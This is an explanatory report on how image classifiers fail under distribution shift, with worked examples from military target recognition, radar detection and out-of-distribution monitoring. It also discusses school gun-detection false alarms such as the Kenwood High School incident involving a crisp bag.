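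| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The gap was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so collecting more photographs did not close it. Even the 17.8% may be slightly too high, because the sorting was about 98% precise and around a million of the 57 million "photographs" could have been something else.

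The two results are compatible, although the 2024 paper says it directly challenges the 2023 one. CLIP needs sketches in its training data, but not a close match for the particular sketch it is classifying. In the 2024 experiments, a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. So some of what CLIP learned from photographs carried over to renditions once its training data included some of them.

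LAION-C gives somewhat more support to the view that large models have become better at handling new conditions, because its distortions are unlikely to be common on the web. But it distorts ordinary ImageNet photographs, and many of the best models were trained further on ImageNet. For those models, the objects and the style of photography were familiar, and only the distortions were new. In military use, the objects, viewpoints and sensors may all be unfamiliar at once.

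### A missile seen from above

An experimental US Air Force program for finding surface-to-surface missiles performed poorly after a change of viewpoint and sensor. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a 2021 account of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first searched for a single missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. It then searched for several missiles in data from a different sensor, almost directly above. In the second case it was right about 25% of the time, but its own estimate was 90%.

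This was a covariate shift, because an upright missile looks tall and thin from the side and like a small circle from overhead, but it is a missile in both images. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the fall in accuracy. Simpson did not give a sample size or explain what counted as a correct answer. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

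The program's confidence could have done more damage than its low accuracy. A self-rating of 90% matches the stricter of the two thresholds for the trucks in the previous section. But at a true probability of 25%, striking would do less expected harm than holding fire only if missing a target were more than three times as bad as hitting the wrong thing.

Simpson blamed the training data instead of the algorithm. The researcher Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot, told the reporter that programs become "brittle" when too many of their training pictures come from one type of sensor or one viewpoint. A self-driving car company can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians from other angles, but an air force cannot easily do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles, so researchers increasingly generate artificial pictures from real ones.

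The US military used targeting software called Maven in Iran. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are secondhand, and they may not describe the current system because they are more than two years old.

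They also leave out what share of the pictures came from bad conditions. If a quarter of the pictures behind the overall figure of 60% came from bad conditions, where accuracy was 30%, Maven would have been right on 70% of the others. If half did, it would have been right on 90% of the others. An army that knew only the overall figure could not tell which of these very different systems it had.

In war, an opponent can also cause a shift on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the same reporter that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. A test on uncamouflaged vehicles would therefore overstate recall most when the enemy has had time to hide.

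### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite into an image, works by day or night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 260 pieces of research on recognising targets in these images and concluded that the systems remain difficult to use in real operations.

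SAR images show how surfaces scatter microwaves, so they look quite unlike photographs. They contain a grainy noise called speckle, and the pattern of bright points on a vehicle can change when the vehicle turns. Images also differ with the radar's frequency band and resolution. A recogniser trained on images from one radar can therefore be subject to a covariate shift when an army fits a different one, even if the weather and the vehicles are the same.

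Zhou and colleagues want recognisers to cope with new types of target, unseen imaging conditions and different sensors, even with few labelled examples. They warn that methods developed for photographs do not always transfer to radar without adaptation. Most pictures on the web are photographs and drawings, so large models trained on them may be less useful for radar than they were for sketches.

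The tests may also be too easy. For decades, many researchers have relied on MSTAR, a collection of 1990s radar images of military vehicles. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation of complete recognition systems mostly used conditions like MSTAR's rather than cluttered cities or scenes with several targets. A high score under MSTAR-like conditions doesn't measure accuracy in those harder scenes.

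### Detectors that anyone can download

The 2026 test by Liezenga and colleagues shows more directly how publicly available models perform on military pictures. Only the project's partners had access to its recordings from France and Norway, so none of the downloaded detectors could have trained on them. CLIP, by contrast, may have scored well on sketches because it had seen such pictures in training.

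The researchers measured *average precision* (AP). This goes through a detector's boxes from the highest score to the lowest and notes the precision each time it reaches a correct one. It then averages these values over all the real objects, counting zero for any that the detector never found. Suppose a scene has four vehicles, and only the first and third boxes are correct. The AP is

$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + 0 + 0}{4} \approx 0.42$$

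The best detector, a large version of RT-DETR, reached an AP of 29.3% when a box had to have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the label. Objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels were especially hard to detect from the air, and no detector exceeded 10% on them by a stricter measure that also averages over higher IoU thresholds. By the same measure, every downloaded detector scored at least 58% on large, clearly visible people.

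The researchers then trained the detectors further on VisDrone, the collection of drone pictures from Chinese cities. The table shows the effect on a medium-sized version of RT-DETR.

| Version | AP from the air | AP from the ground |
|---|---|---|
| As downloaded | 17.5% | 26.9% |
| After training on VisDrone | 27.1% | 18.9% |

Training the detector on civilian traffic seen from above improved its detection of military vehicles from above but worsened its detection from the ground. Engineers who adapt a detector to a new condition should therefore retest it in the old one.

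All the aerial recordings came from France and all the ground recordings from Norway, so the difference between the columns may partly reflect the landscape or the snow. Liezenga and colleagues also did not test the detectors on civilian pictures with the same two classes, so their results show that the detectors did badly on these recordings, but not how much accuracy they lost between civilian and military scenes. The researchers conclude that developers still need to train detectors on military data.

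### Several kinds of weather at once

A simulator can separate causes that real recordings mix together. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, used one to produce pictures of a city from above, with labelled pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction. They made six training sets of 1,000 pictures each and trained a separate detector on each set. One set had no weather effects, and each of the others had a high level of dust, fog, falling maple leaves, rain or snow.

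They then tested the detectors on new pictures with the same weather and on three sets that combined several kinds of weather. The table gives the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where *P* is precision and *R* is recall.

| Training weather | Same weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
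| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

All six detectors performed about equally well on familiar weather, but the one trained in clear conditions did by far the worst on every mixed set. A buyer who saw only the familiar-weather results could not have predicted this. The other five performed similarly to one another. Their training sets all contained low levels of the other weather effects, so this similarity is not clear evidence that training on one kind of bad weather helps with the rest.

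On mixed set 2, the five detectors trained in bad weather still had a precision of 0.40 to 0.46, but their recall fell to about 0.25, so they missed about three objects in four. The detector trained in clear weather also raised many false alarms, with a precision of 0.16. Ngu and colleagues increased its precision to 0.54 by discarding detections that broke learned rules, such as one against pedestrians overlapping vehicles. Its recall stayed almost as low as before, because discarding detections cannot recover objects the detector never found.

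The whole experiment took place in a simulated city, and real fog and rain could be easier or harder for a detector than the simulated kind. The tests on familiar weather used only 100 pictures each.

### How little operational data is public

Hardly any of this evidence comes from weapons in use. Simpson described the Air Force test in a few sentences, and the Maven figures come from press reports. Liezenga and colleagues' recordings show real military vehicles, but they were made at test sites, and outsiders cannot download them. The public videos from Ukraine that Alblas and colleagues used yielded only 289 pictures, on which accuracy ranged from 45% to 88%.

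Radar researchers face a similar shortage. Zhou and colleagues call for larger datasets and fairer tests. They report that remote sensing has about a quarter as many public code repositories as computer vision, although the two fields publish similar numbers of papers. Liezenga and colleagues want investment in military datasets with more varied places, viewpoints and degrees of concealment.

Armies have reasons to keep such pictures secret. An enemy could use them to work out which camouflage defeats a recogniser, and if the pictures were online, developers might train future models on them and spoil the test. But secrecy usually prevents outsiders from checking a maker's accuracy figure or recalculating it for a different mix of conditions. They would need the results for each condition, which a maker could publish without releasing any pictures.

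## Whether a classifier can tell that it has met something new

An army cannot test a target recogniser in every condition it will meet, so it may want the system to give no answer when a picture is too unlike its training data. A standard classifier cannot do this, because the shares it assigns to its classes always add up to 1. If its only classes are "armoured vehicle", "lorry" and "bus", it has to choose one of those three even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester.

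The shares also depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same shares as the 2, 1 and 0 in the earlier example, even though the negative scores may mean that the network detected hardly any evidence for any class.

Even a share close to 1 does not mean that the object is familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that has learned only to separate cats from dogs. It may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that the classifier uses to tell them apart. Training does not prevent this, because the training set contains no aeroplanes.

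### Calibration

A classifier's *confidence* is its largest share. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a classifier gives each of 100 pictures a confidence of 0.9, it should classify about 90 of them correctly. Engineers can check this on labelled pictures and adjust the scores until they match the share of correct answers, but the match then holds only for pictures of that kind.

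Suppose a recogniser identifies tanks by the long straight tube above the vehicle. In the training region, 90 of every 100 vehicles with such a tube are tanks and 10 are crane lorries, so a confidence of 0.9 for "tank" is calibrated. The army then moves the system to a port, where only 30 of every 100 such vehicles are tanks. The tube looks the same, so the confidence is still 0.9, but the answer is right only 30% of the time. The Air Force's missile finder had a similar gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

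### Radar detectors on a changing sea

Correct labels are seldom available during an operation, but a classifier's average confidence could be used to estimate its accuracy. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested this on radar echoes from the sea off Yantai in China. The recordings cover 71 sessions at hourly intervals in November 2022, in seas from fairly calm to rough. They include two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated target that researchers added.

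Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on a single session, and ran each on the other 70. This gave 560 cases in which they could compare an estimated error rate with the true one. The table shows the average gap between the two, in percentage points.

| Method of estimating the error rate | Target or no target | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Share of answers below a confidence threshold | 27.1 | 31.8 |
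| Comparison with the class proportions in training | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| The same comparison, with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The two confidence methods underestimated the error rate most in the sessions where the detectors did worst. The averages give each range of true error rates equal weight, so those sessions count heavily. Average confidence was fairly accurate when the proportions of classes the detector predicted stayed close to the true proportions.

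Average confidence fails because it is calculated from the detector's confidence in its own answers, without checking them against the correct ones. Suppose half the echoes contain a target, but after a change in the waves the detector answers "no target" every time, with a confidence of 0.95. The estimated error rate is then 5%, but the true rate is 50%.

The method that Zang and colleagues propose uses the proportions of the classes in the training data. If half the training echoes contained a target, it matches 50 of the 100 answers with the label "target", at a cost of 0.95 each, and the other 50 with "no target", at a cost of 0.05 each. It chooses the matching with the lowest total cost. The average cost is then

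$$\frac{50 \times 0.95 + 50 \times 0.05}{100} = 0.50$$

which is the true error rate in this example. But the method assumes that the proportions have stayed roughly the same. If only five of the 100 new echoes contained a target, the true error rate would be 5% and the estimate would still be 50%. The assumption is reasonable for a radar that watches the same buoys for three days. It is much less safe on a road where the number of enemy vehicles can change overnight. The estimate also applies to a whole batch of echoes, so it does not identify the wrong answers.

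### Ways to refuse an answer

To refuse individual inputs, a system needs a score for how familiar each one is and a cut-off. The simplest score is the confidence, so a system might give no answer whenever the largest share is below 0.8. This needs no extra training, and Li and colleagues report that it is still competitive with the best of the more complicated methods, but it has all the weaknesses of confidence described above.

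Distance from the training data is another possible score. Just before its last step, a network has turned the picture into a list of numbers, *h*. The engineer calculates the average list $\mu_c$ for each class *c* and a matrix Σ that records how much the numbers normally vary, alone and together. The distance to the nearest class, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is then

$$D(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

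For a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared difference from the average divided by the variance. A difference of 6 gives (6/2)² = 9 on a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but only (6/6)² = 1 on a feature with a standard deviation of 6. The same difference therefore counts for less on a feature that varies more.

Engineers can also train several copies of a classifier from different random seeds and have the system refuse any input on which the copies disagree. Two copies can give "tank" an average share of 0.5 because the picture is ambiguous to both and each gives 0.5, or because they have learned rules that differ on this picture and one gives 0.95 while the other gives 0.05. If one copy had learned the tracks rule and another the turret rule, the system would refuse to classify a bulldozer but would still flag a burnt-out tank.

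Zang and colleagues note that detectors with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes after a shift, which disagreement between them cannot reveal. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, because more data leave less doubt about the best settings. In their experiment with a related method, adding more pictures of the known classes made the method worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

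### Counting what gets through

Researchers usually compare these methods by setting each one's cut-off so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measuring the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. Papers call that share the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95. If that share is 30%, the system accepts 300 of 1,000 unfamiliar objects as familiar, and the classifier assigns each to a class on its list. "False positive" here means an unfamiliar input accepted as familiar, whether or not the system then flags it as a target.

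The 5% of familiar inputs that the system refuses can outnumber the new inputs. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass a camera and 100 of them are of an unfamiliar kind. With an FPR95 of 30%, the system refuses 70 of these 100, but also 495 of the 9,900 familiar vehicles. Only 70 of the 565 refusals, about 12%, are of unfamiliar vehicles, and an operator who checks every refusal may soon stop paying attention.

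Actual results are often worse than 30%. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, and methods based on the networks' final scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average. The figure depends heavily on how the unfamiliar pictures differ from the familiar ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) used eight collections that each contain one kind of picture. A detector accepted 1.09% of pictures from other domains but 81.21% of pictures showing new classes from the same domain. The paper calls the same-domain case "largely unsolved", and it is the one that matters for telling a new type of vehicle from known ones.

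A buyer cannot infer from a classifier's accuracy how well it can recognize that something is new. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, and found that a version's accuracy did not reliably predict how well the methods worked on it.

### Shifts in aerial pictures

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested publicly available monitoring software. They trained three networks to classify scenes in one collection of aerial pictures, then gave them pictures from two other collections, taken in different places with different equipment. Switching to one of these collections lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.4% and a vision transformer's from 98.8% to 91.5%.

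Six methods that judge one picture at a time mostly missed the change. With the ResNet-18 at the 95% setting, they accepted 83% to 88% of the pictures from the new collection. But Almansour and Tonguz used only classes that the old and new collections shared, so every new picture still belonged to a class on the list, and the network classified 84% of them correctly. FPR95 counts each accepted new picture as a failure, even though refusing all the new pictures would have discarded mostly correct answers.

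Methods that compare a whole group of pictures with the training data generally did better, and their detection rates tended to rise as the group grew from 16 pictures to 32 and 64. Suppose the new pictures are half a standard deviation brighter than the old ones. A single new picture would not stand out, but the average of *N* pictures lies $0.5\sqrt{N}$ standard errors from the old average, which is 2 for 16 pictures and 4 for 64.

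The detection rate is measured only on groups of shifted pictures, so a test that always raised the alarm would score 100%. Collecting a group also takes time. A drone that takes one picture a second needs about a minute to collect 64, and Almansour and Tonguz left this delay out of their timings because it depends on the application. A group test could warn an air force that its drones have flown over unfamiliar terrain, but it is little use to a weapon that must decide about the first vehicle it finds.

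### A new look and a new category

Li and colleagues argue that better cut-offs and formulas will not solve the underlying problem, because neither distance nor confidence measures whether an object belongs to any of the listed categories. Distance measures whether a picture produces unusual numbers inside the network, and confidence measures how clearly one listed class beats the others. Objects outside the listed categories often produce unusual numbers and low confidence, but not always.

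Researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The distance method separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, so its internal numbers for the two largely overlapped. A classifier can also be uncertain about pictures of familiar things. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and the confidence methods barely separated these from pictures of objects outside the listed classes.

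If a crew welds metal sheets and a cage onto a tank so that its outline resembles a shed, the picture is unlike anything in the training set. A monitor may well refuse it, even though the vehicle is still a tank. When fighters bolt a machine gun to the bed of a pickup, most of the picture still matches the civilian pickups in the training set, so a monitor may accept it and the classifier may answer "pickup". That answer correctly describes the vehicle but does not indicate that it has become a weapon.

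The tank is an example of covariate shift. The pickup with a gun is closer to an example of a class that is not on the list. The gun is visible, unlike ammunition under canvas, so an engineer who thought of armed pickups could label pictures of them and train a classifier to recognise them.

A more sensitive monitor might catch the armed pickup, but it would also reject more tanks under mud, nets or extra armour. Hodge and colleagues describe this as a conflict between detecting subtle changes of category and tolerating harmless changes of appearance. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should cope with a given change or report it. An army would probably want its recogniser to still identify a tank with extra armour, but to report the gun on a pickup as a change.

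### Replies to the objection

The obvious remedy is to train the network with examples of unfamiliar things. In one version, it learns to assign equal probability to every class when it sees such examples. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of new classes in most of their tests, but cut accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10%. The recogniser in the example could therefore miss more tanks with extra armour.

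Another version adds a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice. Such a class therefore works best on things that resemble the examples collected for it. Uber's software also had an "unknown" class, but the car still killed the pedestrian in Arizona.

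Larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar things. In a 2021 study that Hodge and colleagues cite, CLIP was given only the names of unfamiliar classes and detected pictures of them with over 90% accuracy, although they closely resembled familiar ones. An operator could type "pickup with a mounted gun", but this extends the list and still depends on somebody foreseeing the case. Li and colleagues accept that training on more data and more classes usually helps. In their hardest comparison, however, the error with a very large model was still over 5%, even when a simple classifier was given labelled examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar pictures. Methods without those examples did worse.

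Some reported failures come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, to a test that treated memos as an unfamiliar type of document although the network had trained on them. When he retrained the network without memos, the same method scored 0.911. This does not rebut Li and colleagues, because in 19 corrected tests a simple classifier with labelled examples of the unfamiliar class still did better than the methods without them, though the gap was small for memos.

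### What a monitor can support

Hodge and colleagues see such monitors as one part of a *safety case*, a body of evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. During development, a monitor can reveal gaps in the training data, and its results can inform the decision to release the system. In operation, an alert can call a human operator or switch the system to a safer mode with reduced performance. Repeated alerts can prompt engineers to retrain the classifier and revise the safety case.

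The review recommends setting numerical requirements for a monitor, such as a maximum share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at a given share of familiar ones. It also warns against treating such figures as a measure of safety, because a monitor that is right 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, some of which could be serious. Hodge and colleagues consider the common approximations that use several copies of a network insufficient for most safety-critical systems in operation, but useful for testing those systems beforehand. Few of the papers they reviewed report how long a method takes to run, and even fewer give the longest time it could take.

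An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is new to the robot but irrelevant to avoiding collisions, so an ideal monitor would ignore it and react only to changes that matter for that task.

A familiar input is not necessarily safe to act on. If a weapon held fire whenever its monitor flagged an input as unfamiliar, it might spare a combine harvester that the classifier had taken for a tank. This rule would not protect a tank crew who had just surrendered, because the monitor would not flag their tank.

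## Gun detection in schools

Some schools run a classifier on their security cameras to look for guns, and people check what it flags before anyone acts. Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes one such system. More than 600 American schools use it, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Baltimore County in Maryland bought it in 2023, and a false alarm there in October 2025 led officials to publish a lot about how the system works.

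### From camera to police

WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023) reported that the county first planned to connect Omnilert to over 6,000 existing cameras to find "unconcealed" guns. Later counts range from 7,000 to 9,500 cameras. The limit to "unconcealed" guns makes the target profile different from the intended target set. A school wants to know about every gun on its grounds, but a pistol in a backpack cannot match a profile built from camera images.

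When the software finds a match, Omnilert's staff look at the picture. If they approve it, the alert goes to the school system's safety department, which either validates it and calls the police or cancels it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their information, as Baltimore County Public Schools explained in its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*.

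### Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, he said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon*. They found only the bag.

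The school system's timeline shows how the alert reached the police:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review the picture and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local police station because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

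Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported on the incident in November 2025, and the Baltimore Banner describes the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

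The school system said it had trained its principals in person, but it gave the investigators no attendance records. According to WMAR-2 News, the investigators also found that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing the text messages with Omnilert's app so that everybody sees the same thing, and training staff and police twice a year.

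Omnilert blamed the classifier's mistake on the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. The investigators attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip. They said the bag itself had not triggered it. If they are right, a phone could have set off the same alert. An engineer could test this by running the classifier on two edited versions of the footage, one with a phone in place of the bag and one with the hand at a different angle.

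Allen is Black, and some of the complaints that prompted the investigation claimed that the software targets students of colour. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software does not consider race or gender, only a moving object. That does not rule out bias, because skin colour and clothing affect the pixels, so a classifier can make more mistakes about one group even if nobody gives it information about race. A better test would compare false alarms when students with different skin colours hold the same objects in the same light. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the boys had been white, a question that testing the software cannot answer.

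Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and several others on 17 November 2026. No court has ruled on their allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, they allege in the complaint that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90% and that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of Allen more than ten minutes after the cancellation. The students also allege that the officers had this picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*.

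### Ten guns among a million objects

Suppose a detector finds 90% of guns and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless objects. If it examines a million objects and ten of them are guns, it flags 9 guns and about 1,000 harmless objects. Its precision is 9/1,009, or about 0.9%. In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the share of harmless objects that the detector flags and π the share of objects that are guns, then

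$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Finding all ten guns would raise the precision only to 1.0%. For half the alerts to be real, *f* would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009%, or one false alert per 111,000 harmless objects.

Baltimore County's record looks similar. The inspector general found that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required them to notify the police. The lawsuit calls the remaining alerts, more than 99%, false positives that needed no police response, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. But an alert can be correct without requiring a call to the police. For instance, a camera might record the pistol on a resource officer's belt, and the classifier would be right to flag a gun. So the share of alerts that showed no gun may be somewhat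 below 99%.

The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. With 9,500 cameras, that would be one false alarm per camera about every 790 days. If every camera supplied one picture a second for a seven-hour school day, the system would examine about 239 million pictures a day and raise a false alarm for about one in 20 million. The picture rate is an assumption made for this calculation, and Omnilert's staff may have rejected other false matches before the school saw them. Still, a system can classify nearly every picture correctly even if nearly all of its alarms are false.

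The alleged 90% confidence rating is easy to misread for the same reason. Suppose the classifier was calibrated on a collection in which half the objects were guns, so a score of 90% meant odds of 9 to 1 that the object was a gun. With ten guns per million objects, correcting for label shift reduces those odds to about 1 to 11,000. Omnilert may have used different proportions or adjusted its scores. Still, anyone who sees "90%" next to a picture of a boy's hand is likely to think the boy is probably armed.

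Scanners at school doors use a different technology but have the same difficulty. In Baltimore City, a separate school district, 27 high schools have scanners made by Evolv. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system*, the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% of these, or 4,200, trigger an alert. Nearly all the alerts are for things such as laptops and drink cans. School officials said the scanners had detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

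### A gun that set off no alert

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old girl and wounded another student, then killed himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but raised no alert.

Omnilert told Undark that the shooter had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running gun detection. A school district spokesman reportedly gave a different reason, that the shooter was not close enough for an accurate reading. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that the spokesman's statement appears in a lawsuit an injured student filed in May 2026.

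If no camera running the software had the gun in view, the classifier made no error, and the failure lay in where the cameras were or which of them ran the software. Omnilert has since advised schools to turn detection on for every eligible camera. If a camera running the software recorded the gun from too far away, the classifier missed it, much as the downloaded detectors missed small vehicles seen from the air.

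A maker can also calculate recall on either visible guns or all guns brought into schools. Suppose students bring 20 guns into a district's schools and only four appear in front of a camera. A detector that flags three of those four has a recall of 75% on visible guns but only 15% on all guns. Parents probably care more about the second figure.

Even a correct alert might have come too late at Antioch. Undark reports a claim that systems of this type need less than five seconds to capture a picture, have a person validate it and send officers. At Kenwood, the school's safety staff took one to two minutes to decide that there was no gun. A reviewer with only a few seconds would probably approve more false alerts, such as those set off by crisp bags.

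### The clarinet

ZeroEyes, a company in Pennsylvania, employs analysts who check its software's alerts before notifying schools or the police. Despite this check, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after the software flagged a student's clarinet (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet as a gun*). The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of "pretending to have a weapon", so the student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle. If so, the pose could have misled the analysts as well as the software.

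ZeroEyes trained its software on more than 100 types of firearm, but that figure doesn't show how many objects that could be mistaken for guns, such as clarinets or umbrellas, were in the training set. The company has released little about its error rates. The school district, which pays $250,000 for the service, would not say whether the software had ever stopped a real threat.

The value of a human check depends on how often the reviewers and the software make the same mistakes. If reviewers pass all 9 real alerts from the earlier example and reject 95% of the 1,000 false ones, 50 false alerts remain and precision is 15%. If a second group did equally well on the remaining alerts, two or three false ones would be left and precision would be about 78%. But the 50 pictures that misled the first group probably show the objects that look most like guns. If the second group rejects only half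 of them, 25 remain and precision is 26%.

Kenwood had two such checks. Omnilert's reviewers approved the picture because, the company said, it looked very much like someone holding a gun. The school's staff then looked at it and cancelled the alert.

### What counts as a gun

Omnilert, the school and the police were not all looking for the same thing.

| Who decides | What counts | What happens next |
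|---|---|---|
| Omnilert | Anything that could be a firearm | A person at the school system reviews the picture |
| School safety staff | A credible threat | They call the police |
| Police | A reported person with a weapon | Armed officers go to the school |

These definitions can reasonably differ because the consequences of a mistake differ. Under the earlier threshold rule, which compares the harm of the two errors, the software should flag anything with more than a 0.01% chance of being a gun if missing a gun is 9,999 times as bad as wasting a minute of a reviewer's time. If missing a gun is 19 times as bad as sending armed officers to an unarmed teenager, officers should go only when the probability exceeds 5%. A reviewer should therefore check an average alert in the example, which has a 0.9% chance of being real, but that probability is too low to justify an armed response.

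Problems start when doubt about an alert is lost between one row of the table and the next. The principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article. But the officers who arrived were responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

The companies have not kept to one definition either. Techdirt's *Student Gets Handcuffed, Searched At Gunpoint* (2025) quotes marketing text in which Omnilert says its detection "goes beyond identifying guns to finding active shooter threats", using training pictures that it selects and labels by hand. An active shooter is a person in a particular role, and a still picture of a hand shows little about that role. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that Omnilert has also claimed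 its system "distinguishes guns from inert objects" such as phones and hand tools.

ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", so it counts replicas as successes. This is defensible, since a child with a realistic toy gun may be in danger from the police. But a precision figure that includes toys cannot be compared with one that counts only firearms.

### Did the system work as intended?

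After the Kenwood incident, Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed". The county's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, agreed that the program "did what it was supposed to do", CBS News reported in *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*. This is fair if the software is supposed to flag anything that could be a gun, but almost any false alarm counts as a success on that definition, so the claim means little without a limit on how many false alarms are acceptable. The software made a mistake by the standard in Omnilert's own marketing, and the company called the alert a "false positive", according to Government Technology.

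The answer also depends on what "the system" includes. If it includes every step from the classifier to the principal's response, it did not work as anyone intended. The classifier flagged a harmless object, and Omnilert's reviewers approved the picture. The school's safety staff corrected both mistakes within about two minutes, but the principal mistakenly acted on the alert they had already cancelled. She had received it because of the district's notification settings, which, according to the complaint, had Omnilert notify administrators and police as soon as the company's reviewers approved an alert, before the school's own staff had checked it.

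Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", blaming what happened after the review. That is a strong defence in this case, because the school's review reached the right answer. But the classifier's error rate determines how often people must handle a false alert correctly. If the county has 12 false alerts a day and one in 1,000 reaches the police despite being cancelled, a case like Kenwood will happen about every 83 days. Halving either the number of false alerts or the share that reaches the police would halve the frequency of such cases.

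In November 2025, weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School. Staff moved the students while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

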